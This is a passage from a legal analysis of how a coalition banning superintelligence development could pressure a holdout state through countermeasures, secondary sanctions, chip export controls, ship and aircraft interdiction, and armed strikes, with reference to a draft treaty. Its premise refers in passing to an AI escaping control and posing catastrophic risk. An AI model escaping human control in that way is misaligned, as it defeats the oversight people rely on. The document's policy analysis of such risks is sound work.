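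The coalition would have to identify some other breach, and that breach would determine what it could demand. Suppose State H had failed to assess the risk to its neighbours, as the no-harm rule arguably requires. Coalition members could suspend an obligation to State H until it carried out a proper assessment, but they would have to restore the obligation even if the cluster kept running. If State H had broken a promise to an exporter not to use its chips for large training runs, the exporter could suspend an obligation until the runs stopped. The coalition could demand compliance with the whole prohibition only if State H had disobeyed a Security Council order imposing it.

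States may never be able to justify breaking WTO rules as a countermeasure. In 2006 Mexico defended a tax on soft drinks as a response to an American breach of a different trade agreement. The Appellate Body rejected the defence, partly because accepting it would have required WTO panels to decide disputes under non-WTO treaties.

States that have suffered no direct injury may also lack the right to take countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case, the United States claimed to be responding to Nicaraguan support for rebels in neighbouring countries. The International Court of Justice said that only the victims of those acts, El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica, could have been justified in taking proportionate countermeasures. Some lawyers give this passage less weight when a third state uses only economic measures, because the case was mainly about American military action.

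In 2001 the Commission left open whether states that were not injured may take countermeasures, even when the duty breached is owed to all states, because it found too little practice to decide. Practice has grown since. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that Russia had not attacked froze around $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and many lawyers think the freeze could only be justified as a countermeasure. But few of those governments have clearly said that they acted on that basis, so the freeze is weaker evidence of a rule.

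The coalition's legal position would be simpler against a party that broke the treaty. Under the Commission's articles, a breach of a treaty such as a disarmament agreement can injure every other party, because each party's restraint depends on the others'. Every coalition member could then take countermeasures in its own right. The coalition cannot use that argument against State H, which never promised the same restraint.

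### Secondary sanctions

Suppose a dealer in a neutral country wants to sell a thousand advanced chips to State H. The neutral country has not joined the prohibition, and the sale is legal there. Secondary sanctions penalize people like this dealer, who are from a third country but do business with a sanctioned state.

A coalition government could tell the dealer that anyone who supplies State H may not sell in its market or hold an account at its banks. This would regulate access to the government's own territory. In customary law it is close to an ordinary refusal to trade, though trade and investment agreements may still protect the dealer. If the government instead fined or prosecuted the dealer under its own law for a sale between two foreigners in a foreign country, it would need jurisdiction over that sale.

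The *Lotus* judgment left states wide discretion to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but governments today usually expect a genuine connection between a state and the conduct it regulates. The possible connections vary greatly in strength.

Territory is the firmest basis for jurisdiction. If the dealer's staff negotiated the sale in a coalition country or shipped the chips through its ports, that country could apply its law to what they did there. Nationality is nearly as firm a basis, so a coalition member can forbid its own citizens and companies to take part anywhere. Jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries is more doubtful. The ICJ held in 1970 that a company normally has the nationality of the state where it was incorporated and has its registered office, even if foreigners own it. The United States nonetheless applies its sanctions on Cuba and Iran to foreign companies that Americans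 own or control.

The effects doctrine comes mainly from competition law. American and European authorities punish foreign cartels that raise prices in their markets, and EU judges ask whether the effects are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. A superintelligence that escaped control would have substantial effects, but one sale of a thousand chips would not produce them immediately, because State H would still have to build the cluster, train a dangerous system and lose control of it.

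Governments also claim protective jurisdiction over foreigners who threaten their basic security from abroad, for instance by counterfeiting their currency. An AI coalition might fairly argue that helping to build a superintelligence is a greater threat than counterfeiting. No court appears to have accepted this argument for sales of computer hardware, and the neutral country would reply that its dealer had sold a legal product.

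### American technology in foreign chips

The United States often bases its export controls on the origin of technology. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American software or equipment can need an American export licence, even if it contains no American parts. In October 2022 the United States used the rule to keep advanced foreign-made chips from reaching China. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability*, all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States. A coalition that included the United States could therefore reach nearly every useful chip, including the dealer's.

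Other governments contested an earlier version of this claim. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign companies that used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so a government has no authority over foreigners just because they hold items that originated in its country. A Dutch court ordered a local subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment anyway, and the administration lifted the ban that November.

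The rule is easiest to defend as a condition of sale. If a factory buys an American machine after agreeing not to use it for State H's orders, it has accepted the limit. That reasoning is weaker if the United States announces the limit years after the factory bought the machine, and weaker still against a dealer who never did business with an American. The United States can still withhold spare parts and software updates from the factory, because customary law does not oblige it to keep supplying them.

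### BNP Paribas and the dollar

A payment in dollars can create a connection with the United States even when neither the buyer nor the seller is American, because foreign banks usually settle such payments through accounts in New York. If the dealer's bank accepted dollars from State H, the money would probably pass briefly through American territory.

In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions by moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Its staff had removed names from payment messages so that American banks would not notice. The bank agreed to pay almost $9 billion, and New York's banking regulator suspended part of its dollar clearing for a year.

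Strictly speaking, these were primary sanctions, not secondary ones. American law forbids anyone in the United States to provide services to the sanctioned clients, and BNP Paribas had caused banks there to do so without knowing it. The United States had a reasonable territorial claim because the deception reached banks in New York. French politicians still objected that an American penalty had fallen on business that was largely legal in Europe, and a brief electronic transfer gives the United States only a weak connection to a trade between foreigners.

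The case is limited as a precedent because no judge had to decide a contested claim about jurisdiction. A bank with large American operations could not easily risk a trial. The case does show that a coalition controlling a major currency can make foreign banks cautious even where the law is unclear. This method would fail if State H paid in a currency that did not clear through a coalition country.

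Under some American sanctions on Iran, a foreign bank that handles significant business for certain Iranian clients can lose its accounts in the United States, even if it made the payments in euros. In these cases, American officials refuse to do business with the bank but do not claim that it has committed a crime.

### Blocking laws and the protest against them

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed American laws, gives no effect to foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies claim compensation for losses. A company that would suffer serious damage by refusing to comply can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

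The main test of the EU's blocking statute began when Telekom Deutschland cancelled telephone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank under American sanctions. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that the statute applies even if no American official has ordered a company to comply with the sanctions. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive. The judges also told national courts to consider whether reversing the cancellation would cost the company too much, and whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

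That compromise shows that a blocking law can do little for a company with more to lose in America than in Iran. Many European companies left Iran after 2018 despite the statute. The dealer's government could pass a similar law to protect sales to State H, but it could not make an American or Chinese customer buy from the dealer again.

China issued its own blocking rules in January 2021. They require Chinese people and companies to report foreign measures that improperly stop them from trading with a third country, and let the commerce ministry forbid compliance. Injured Chinese companies can sue those who comply. A June 2021 law against foreign sanctions also lets China retaliate against people who help make or carry out measures it considers discriminatory.

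The UN General Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, and its resolutions object specifically to the embargo's effects on other countries. The vote was 187 to 2 in 2024 and 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions, in October 2025. These votes are good evidence that most governments dislike extraterritorial sanctions on Cuba, but weaker evidence that international law generally bans such sanctions, since many of the same governments impose sanctions themselves.

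Courts have left the question mostly open. The European Union challenged the American law on Cuba at the WTO in 1996 but dropped the case after a political settlement. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* suggests the Russian transit ruling could affect a new dispute over that law, because Washington could no longer expect a panel to accept its security claim without review. The ICJ decided in 2021 that it could hear Iran's claims, brought under its 1955 treaty with the United States, about American measures aimed at Iran's trade with third countries. It left the lawfulness of those measures for a later stage.

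Defenders of secondary sanctions reply that nobody has a right to use another country's banks or markets. They say the dealer can still supply State H if it
 chooses, and its government can still let it, while the coalition is only choosing its own business partners, as the Nicaragua judgment allows. This argument is strong when the penalty is loss of access, but it does not justify a fine or a prison sentence for the sale itself, and it assumes that no trade agreement guarantees the access. Critics also doubt that the dealer's choice is free when the alternative is losing access to the dollar. But the law has no clear test for when economic pressure becomes unlawful coercion, and the judges in 1986 did not treat even a total embargo as unlawful coercion.

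### Sanctions practice since 2025

Recent EU practice has weakened some of the loudest objections to secondary sanctions. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned an Indian refinery part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, and in October it added two Chinese refineries because they bought large amounts of Russian oil. European officials maintain that their sanctions are not extraterritorial, since they bind only people and business within the EU's jurisdiction. This argument is very close to the American defence of sanctions based on market access.

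In August 2025 President Trump added 25 percentage points to the US tariff on most Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. The increase burdened exporters of clothing and shrimp who had nothing to do with oil, while China, another very large buyer, faced no equivalent tariff. Such selectivity would make it harder to argue in good faith that the GATT's security exception applied. Trump removed the extra tariff in February 2026, saying that India had agreed to stop the purchases. Later that month the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used does not authorise tariffs. An American threat of tariffs against State H's suppliers would now need another basis in American law, even if international law allowed it.

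American chip policy has also become less consistent. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain advanced chips made by the Chinese company Huawei could violate American export rules, reasoning that American technology had probably helped to produce them. China threatened legal action against anyone who complied with the warning, so a company using the chips could face American penalties for keeping them or Chinese penalties for giving them up. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case, after Trump had said the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. A government that allows sales of a restricted product in return for a share of the proceeds will find it harder to persuade a WTO panel that it blocks sales to State H only for security reasons.

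China has adopted the kind of extraterritorial control it used to condemn. On 9 October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. The rule also covered some goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. China would review applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI research with potential military uses. China suspended the rule for a year that November, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea.

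If the United States and China led the prohibition together, they could combine American control over chip-making technology with Chinese control over materials. Neither could easily tell the dealer's government that such rules were unlawful in principle, and each would have less reason to protect companies that broke the other's rules. Until the shipment left port, these measures would pose little risk to a dealer who had no business in either country, had already bought the chips, and took payment in State H's currency.

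## May ships and aircraft carrying AI chips to a holdout be stopped?

Suppose the dealer in the neutral country ships the thousand chips that State H ordered. Coalition officials may search the shipment if it enters one of their ports or airports, and may seize it if their own law allows. On the high seas, they generally need permission from the ship's flag state, the country that registered it. No treaty in force lets them board a foreign ship just because it carries AI chips.

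### Ports and coastal waters

A port is part of the coastal state's territory, so customs officers there may search a foreign merchant ship and seize goods that break local law, even if the ship is only stopping on its way elsewhere. That law must cover goods in transit. If State H is a WTO member, the port state also owes it freedom of transit and would have to rely on the security or health exception. But a careful shipper would avoid coalition ports.

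The territorial sea extends up to twelve nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it unless their passage threatens the coastal state's peace, good order or security. *Implications of Reflagging of Shadow Tankers to Russia* (Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock, 2026) summarises the activities that make passage non-innocent, such as weapons exercises, intelligence gathering and serious deliberate pollution. These all take place during the passage. Even ships carrying nuclear materials may pass if they have the right documents and take special precautions. A coastal state would therefore struggle to argue that carrying AI chips makes passage non-innocent, however dangerous State H's later use of them might be.

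Coastal states have less power in international straits such as Dover. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock explain that a coastal state can generally board a ship there only if the ship breaks traffic or safety rules and causes or threatens major damage to the marine environment. In a further zone, up to 24 miles from the coast, a state may enforce its customs laws, but a ship carrying cargo bound for another country has probably not broken them.

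### The high seas

Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), a ship on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, unless the convention or another treaty expressly makes an exception. The United States is not among the convention's 172 parties, but McLaughlin (2026), in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, notes that states widely accept the convention's rules as customary law that also binds non-parties.

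Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things:

- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- It is engaged in the slave trade.
- It is making unauthorised broadcasts, and the warship's state has jurisdiction over them.
- It has no nationality.
- It has the same nationality as the warship, although it flies a foreign flag or refuses to show one.

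Lawyers call this the right of visit. An officer first checks the ship's papers, and may search further only if the suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation. The same rules apply in the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and mineral resources.

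No cargo other than slaves gives a foreign warship a right of visit. Even for drug smuggling, the convention only requires states to cooperate. State H could also send the chips home on one of its own naval vessels, which are immune from boarding.

### The air

Aircraft have fewer rights than ships. The 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention) gives each state complete sovereignty over the air above its land and territorial sea, and aircraft have no right of innocent passage there. Scheduled flights need permission to cross, which many governments have granted one another by treaty. A charter flight may cross without asking first, but the state below can require it to land. Officials may search any foreign civil aircraft when it lands or departs, as long as they don't delay it unreasonably.

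Article 35 of the Chicago Convention probably fits AI chips better than any other existing rule. It forbids aircraft from carrying munitions over a state without that state's permission, and lets the state ban other goods for reasons of public order and safety. The state must apply such a ban equally to its own airlines on international routes. A coalition member could therefore forbid every airline from carrying AI chips to State H through its airspace, without having to show that a chip is a weapon.

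A state enforcing the ban could not shoot at a civilian plane that ignored it. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing all 269 people on board, governments added Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, which says that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The article also confirms that a state may order an aircraft over its territory to land if it has reasonable grounds to think the aircraft is being used for a purpose inconsistent with the convention's aims. A pilot must obey a lawful order, but if the pilot flies on, the state can do little beyond escorting the plane and taking action against the airline later.

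Closing airspace to all of a country's aircraft is more contentious. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states barred Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the council of the UN's aviation agency. The ICJ held in 2020 that the council could hear the case, but the governments settled their dispute before the council ruled.

States have no right of visit over aircraft flying above the high seas. In October 1985, American fighters intercepted an Egyptian airliner over the Mediterranean and forced it to land in Sicily because it was carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. Egypt called this piracy. The incident is a weak precedent for intercepting a cargo of chips, because the hijackers had seized a ship and killed a man.

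### The So San

On 9 December 2002, the Spanish frigate *Navarra* intercepted the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea, in the most famous case of a navy finding a cargo it could not keep. The ship was registered in Cambodia, according to Ahlström's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005), but sources disagree about whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. The boarding party found sacks of cement and, under them, fifteen North Korean short-range missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, which is used in rocket engines. The Spanish then handed the ship over to the Americans.

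Doubt about the ship's nationality gave the Spanish a reason to board. But Yemen said that it had bought the missiles, and no treaty forbade the purchase. Within days the United States conceded that it had no clear authority to seize the cargo and let the ship deliver it. The coalition would have an even weaker claim to a legal shipment of computer hardware than the United States had to ballistic missiles hidden under cement.

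### The Proliferation Security Initiative

On 31 May 2003, less than six months after the *So San* sailed on, President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its eleven founders were the United States, Australia, Japan and eight European countries (Acronym Institute, *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) Meeting, Paris, September 3-4*). By September they had settled on a cautious set of political commitments, the *Statement of Interdiction Principles*, though they had seemed ready to act more aggressively at an earlier meeting in Brisbane, according to a Naval War College professor's article, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*.

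The principles cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the means of delivering them, and related materials. Participants agree not to transport such cargo to countries or groups "of proliferation concern", to share intelligence, and to strengthen their own laws. They also agree to search suspect ships under their own flags and to seriously consider letting other participants do so. They agree to stop suspect ships in their ports and coastal waters, and to require suspect aircraft in their airspace to land. Each commitment applies only as far as national and international law already permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) therefore describes the initiative as an effort to use existing powers, with no new legal framework. By June 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had endorsed the principles. Russia joined in 2004, but China,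 India and Indonesia stayed out.

Supporters most often cite the operation involving the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship flying the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. In October 2003 American and British intelligence learned that it was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. Germany asked the owner to divert the ship to Taranto, in Italy, where officials removed the containers. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. American officials credited the initiative, although others involved said the operation had started separately. Nobody had to board the ship by force on the high seas, because its owner cooperated and Italy had jurisdiction in its own port.

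The United States gained some new authority to board ships through separate treaties with eleven flag states, beginning with Liberia in February 2004 and later including Panama and the Marshall Islands. If American officers suspect a Liberian ship of carrying cargo related to weapons of mass destruction, they ask Liberia for permission to board. If Liberia does not answer within two hours, they may board. Liberia keeps the first right to decide what happens to the ship and its cargo. Each treaty covers only the other country's ships and only that kind of cargo.

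China says it shares the initiative's aim but worries that interdictions may go beyond international law. In July 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Ports in the Gulf would not let the ship dock, and it waited at sea for weeks. China finally agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, and the inspectors found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise or pay compensation.

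Other critics object that a few governments choose which countries are "of proliferation concern". Indonesia feared for its rights over its own waters, and North Korea said in 2009 that it would treat South Korea's participation as a declaration of war. Participants reply that the principles require every action to comply with international law, and that they seek the flag state's consent. This answers the charge of illegality well, but it also means the initiative would not help the coalition stop a ship whose flag state refused consent.

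### The 2005 protocol and the Security Council

After the *Achille Lauro* hijacking, governments agreed a convention in 1988 on unlawful acts against ships. A 2005 protocol, in force since July 2010, added the transport of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the convention's list of crimes. It also covers equipment and software, including ordinary commercial goods, that would significantly contribute to making such a weapon, if the person transporting them intends that use. AI chips might qualify if State H wanted them to design nuclear warheads, but chips for medicine and chatbots would not, even if the coalition feared that they would lead to a superintelligence.

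A party that suspects such a shipment must ask the flag state for permission to board. The flag state may agree, inspect the ship itself, join in the inspection or refuse. It can also declare in advance that others may board if it doesn't answer within four hours.

The Security Council has used a similar rule for North Korea. In June 2009, resolution 1874 called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent. A flag state that refused had to order the ship to a convenient port for inspection. Two years later an American destroyer approached the *Light*, a North Korean-crewed ship suspected of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. Belize, the flag state, gave permission to board, but the captain refused. The Americans followed the ship but did not force their way aboard, and it eventually turned back.

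In September 2017 the United States proposed letting navies use force to stop ships on a UN list. China and Russia objected, and the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2375, which still required the flag state's consent for an inspection. If the flag state neither allowed an inspection nor sent the ship to port, the Council's sanctions committee could list the ship, and the flag state would then have to deregister it. In December the Council ordered states to impound any ship in their ports that they reasonably believed had broken the sanctions.

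The Security Council can also authorise inspections without the flag state's consent. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock cite resolutions 665 and 787, which authorised states to halt shipping and check cargoes to enforce sanctions on Iraq in 1990 and the former Yugoslavia in 1992. In 2016, to stop arms reaching Libya, the Council required navies to make good-faith efforts to obtain consent but let them inspect without it. European forces had that power in November 2020, but still ended their search of a Turkish ship, the *Roseline A*, when Turkey objected.

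A chip embargo on State H could copy the inspection clause from the Libyan arms embargo. Without such a clause, the embargo would oblige other states to withhold chips but would not allow a navy to board a foreign ship. The coalition would therefore need to negotiate the clause along with the embargo, and a permanent member willing to accept the embargo might still veto boardings.

### The Cuban quarantine

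In October 1962 the United States stopped ships without the Security Council's approval, after it found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a "quarantine" against further deliveries of offensive weapons. He avoided the word "blockade", which suggested an act of war. The Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas, recommended that its members take measures, including armed force, to keep such weapons out of Cuba. On 26 October American sailors boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese ship chartered by the Soviet Union, and let it continue when they found no weapons.

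American lawyers based their case for the Cuban quarantine on the OAS recommendation rather than self-defence. Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional bodies to take "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation. The lawyers argued that a recommendation was not enforcement action, since no member had to follow it, and that the Council had in effect accepted the quarantine by not condemning it. Critics found both arguments weak, because stopping foreign ships at gunpoint is coercion whether or not anyone ordered it, and because the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. The Soviet Union called the quarantine piracy but turned most of the affected ships around, so the legal dispute was never settled.

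The Cuban precedent appeals to the coalition because the United States acted against a cargo before anyone had attacked, but that cargo was nuclear missiles. The OAS was also an established regional organisation to which Cuba belonged, although the other members had excluded its government. The AI coalition spans the world, so it is not a regional body in any ordinary sense, and State H does not belong to it. The General Assembly's definition of aggression also includes the blockade of another state's ports.

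### Sanctioned tankers in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently boarded many ships without the Council's authorisation, mostly tankers of the "shadow fleet", which moves oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela despite Western sanctions. They have usually relied on the right to visit a stateless ship. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock list seven tankers in the Russian trade that European authorities stopped between April 2025 and May 2026 over doubts about their flags. The last was the *Tagor*, which French forces boarded more than 400 nautical miles west of Brittany, according to The Maritime Executive's *France Boards Sanctioned Shadow Fleet Tanker in the Atlantic* (2026). Russia called the boarding piracy.

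Diplomatic pressure can make a ship stateless. *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Cameroon, under European pressure, struck the *Smyrtos* and about 35 other vessels off its register. British marines boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel that month. *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) cites Article 110 as the basis, but also places the boarding in British territorial waters, where Article 110 does not apply. In territorial waters, the better argument is that a stateless ship has no flag state to claim a right of passage for it.

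Lawyers disagree about what a navy may do once it confirms that a ship is stateless. Some hold that any state may exercise jurisdiction over the ship, while others require some connection with it, such as the nationality of the owner or crew, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The United States acts on the broader view. In April 2026 it boarded the *Tifani* and the *Majestic X* in the Indian Ocean, and later went to court to confiscate both ships and about 4 million barrels of Iranian oil, worth nearly $600 million, according to Tua's *U.S. Boardings Neutralize Iranian Regime's Shadow Fleet*.

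The European Union was more cautious with the *Soufia 1*, an empty tanker that Spanish sailors boarded in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026. They confirmed that it had no valid flag, then let it go. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the right to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions. France and Britain arranged a meeting in Paris for 4 December to consider more boardings.

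The hardest case is the *Bella 1*. The United States began chasing it in December 2025, when it was falsely flying Guyana's flag. During the chase, Russia registered the ship under a new name, *Marinera*, and asked the United States to stop the pursuit. American forces seized it south of Iceland on 7 January 2026 with British help. McLaughlin finds the seizure hard to defend. States have wide freedom to decide which ships to register, and in 2014 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states may not reject a flag on the ground that the flag state supervises its ships poorly. Parker, a fellow at Australia's Lowy Institute, thinks the American boardings of tankers appear lawful, but expects lawyers to argue about this seizure for years. She stresses that American sanctions are domestic law and give no right under international law to board a foreign ship.

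Russia has since put many more tankers under its own flag. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock counted 148 by the end of May 2026, and say stateless ships have almost disappeared from the Russian trade as a result. Russia's legal responsibility for the tankers is now clearer, but European governments have lost their main ground for boarding them and are unlikely to risk a direct confrontation. State H could protect its supply ships in the same way.

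Mistakes about jurisdiction can also be expensive. Finland prosecuted officers of the *Eagle S*, a tanker suspected of damaging undersea cables in December 2024, but a court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Finland became liable for €192,722 in the defendants' legal costs, according to the National Maritime Foundation's *Statelessness and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law*.

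### The dealer's thousand chips

Suppose the dealer puts the chips on a Liberian container ship, and a coalition warship meets it on the high seas. The ship's papers are in order, so the right of visit does not apply. If the warship is American, its captain cannot use the 2004 agreement with Liberia either, because the chips have no known connection with weapons of mass destruction. For the same reason, the Proliferation Security Initiative, the 2005 protocol and resolution 1540 do not cover the chips.

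The captain can still ask Liberia for permission, because a flag state may consent to a boarding for any reason. Liberia would also have to agree to a seizure, and if it has no law against carrying the chips, it might have to compensate the dealer, whose sale was legal. The coalition might do better to follow the example of the *BBC China* and persuade the shipping line to unload the container at a coalition port. A line with thousands of other customers has little reason to risk losing access to American and Chinese ports for one container.

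Shadow fleet tankers are easier to stop than this ship because they often fly false or doubtful flags, while a major container line's ship flies a valid one. If State H sent its own merchant ship to collect the chips, the coalition could ask only State H for permission to stop it.

The dealer would more likely use a plane. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging, so the whole order would weigh about 21 tonnes and fit on one large cargo aircraft. Even the 10,000 chips for State H's full cluster would need only two or three flights. If the plane crossed a coalition member's territory, that government could order it to land and seize the chips under a ban on carrying them. But the coalition would have no right to intercept a plane that flew only over the high seas and countries friendly to State H. The flight would also last only hours, leaving little time to detect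 the shipment and obtain anyone's consent.

### Boarding agreements among the parties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" among its Protective Actions. A thousand chips in one container would count as such a cluster under its definitions. But the draft has no procedure for boarding ships. A party whose ship was stopped could argue that it had agreed only to tolerate necessary and proportionate measures, and had not given up its exclusive jurisdiction over the ship.

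A separate boarding agreement could settle this. Each party would consent in advance to inspections of its ships when there was credible evidence that they were carrying more than a set number of AI chips to a non-party. Each party would also name an office to answer requests at any hour, and failure to reply within two hours would count as permission. The agreement would also have to say who may keep any chips that are found and who pays if the inspectors find none.

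Fishing states accepted a similar arrangement in a 1995 UN agreement. It lets members of a regional fisheries organisation board vessels of any other party to the agreement on the high seas the organisation covers, even if the vessel's flag state does not belong to the organisation. It gives them no such power over ships from countries that have not joined the agreement.

The parties would also need to make unauthorised deliveries a crime for their own ships and airlines, wherever they operate. That would give inspectors a legal basis for seizure as well as search. The draft already requires parties to give fourteen days' notice of any chip transfer and wait for approval. This rule would help supply the evidence, because officials could treat chips from a party's factory as suspect if they turned up on an unapproved route.

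Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage. If they joined a boarding agreement, the coalition could board a large part of the merchant fleet without asking permission each time. State H could still buy a cargo plane, register it at home and collect the chips from the neutral country. If the route avoided coalition airspace, the coalition could lawfully stop the plane only with the Security Council's authority or a valid claim of self-defence.

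## May states use force or sabotage to stop a holdout?

Suppose State H finishes its cluster and prepares its first large training run while the Security Council is deadlocked. The coalition could then stop the run only by disabling the cluster inside State H, either by bombing or by hacking it. Without Council authorisation or State H's consent, bombing the cluster would be lawful only as self-defence.

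### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Most lawyers now read it as covering a raid of any length. A coalition lawyer might argue that a quick raid on a data centre is allowed because it takes no land and topples no government, but the ICJ rejected a similar argument from Britain in *Corfu Channel*, after the British navy had swept Albanian waters for mines without permission.

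Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. Other states may help the victim if it asks them to, which lawyers call collective self-defence. The defenders must report to the Security Council immediately, and under customary law their force must be necessary and proportionate.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force in self-defence. Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar quoted by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions. The strictest allows force only after an attack has occurred, and *Interpreting the right of nations to self-defence* reads Article 51 in much the same way. The second also allows force against an imminent attack. The third allows force to prevent threats further in the future, especially threats to a state's existence, but Milanovic reports that most international lawyers find this untenable. The coalition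 would probably need the third position, because State H is not planning to attack anyone.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the danger. A party could act on credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" work aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. The response could range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on hardware.

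The draft thus applies the word "imminently" to forbidden research, whereas the law of self-defence applies it to an armed attack. Combined with the draft's presumption about large training runs, this would make State H a target as soon as it was about to pass 10^24 FLOP. But DeepSeek-R1 passed that figure in 2025 without causing large-scale harm, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would make a system particularly dangerous. They set the limit low as a precaution, which makes sense for a treaty, but crossing it is poor evidence that a catastrophe is about to happen.

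The article also restrains the attacker. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical and publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the operation to change a government or take territory. Following these rules would help a party show that its force was necessary and proportionate, but the published statement would not replace the report to the Security Council.

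The treaty's Executive Council would review each action afterwards. Because the council acts only when the United States and China agree, either country could block a finding against itself. *Article XII* of the version on the If Anyone Builds It website adds a report to a conference of all the parties.

The parties also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or as a reason to use force, and not to retaliate. State H has made no such promise, and a treaty cannot take away an outsider's rights. If the strike was unlawful, State H could defend itself, ask its allies to join in, and claim reparation. The Security Council and the ICJ could also call the strike aggression, regardless of the parties' promise. Even among the parties, the promise could not make an unlawful strike lawful, because the Charter overrides other treaties and the ban on aggression is a peremptory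 norm.

A party that helped with an unlawful strike could also be responsible, even though the draft might seem to require that help. Under the General Assembly's 1974 definition, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory to commit aggression against a third. A government that lent an airfield for the strike could not use the AI treaty as an excuse.

### Can a data centre be an armed attack?

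In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. State H has used no force. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could justify operations against Chinese AI development as self-defence, and conclude that such development is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack. However, they were writing about a race for national advantage, whereas the coalition fears an AI that kills everyone.

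The coalition would argue that the attack will come from the superintelligence once it escapes. But nobody in State H would have ordered or wanted that attack, and the ICJ has treated intention as relevant. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States relied partly on a mine that had struck a US-flagged tanker during the Iran-Iraq War. The judges noted that the United States had not shown that anyone laid the mine with the specific intention of harming that ship or other American vessels.

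Intention may matter less once a weapon is on its way. If a government fires a missile by mistake, few lawyers would object if the country in its path shot it down. But State H has not yet trained its model, and its engineers may never produce a superintelligence or lose control of one.

The coalition could instead treat an escaped AI as the attacker. The United States and some other governments claim a right to use force against armed groups abroad if the country where they operate is unable or unwilling to stop them. By analogy, the coalition would argue that State H is unable to control its own AI. But many states reject this doctrine even against terrorists, and its supporters still require an actual or imminent attack, whereas the AI in this case does not exist yet.

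### How close must the danger be?

The classic test of imminence comes from a raid in December 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and set fire to the American steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

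The coalition would fail this test while State H was building its cluster, because construction takes months, which leaves time to deliberate. Once the cluster was running, a government that waited until the *Caroline* test was met might have about a day to act before the run passed the treaty's limit, or might not recognise that the test had been met.

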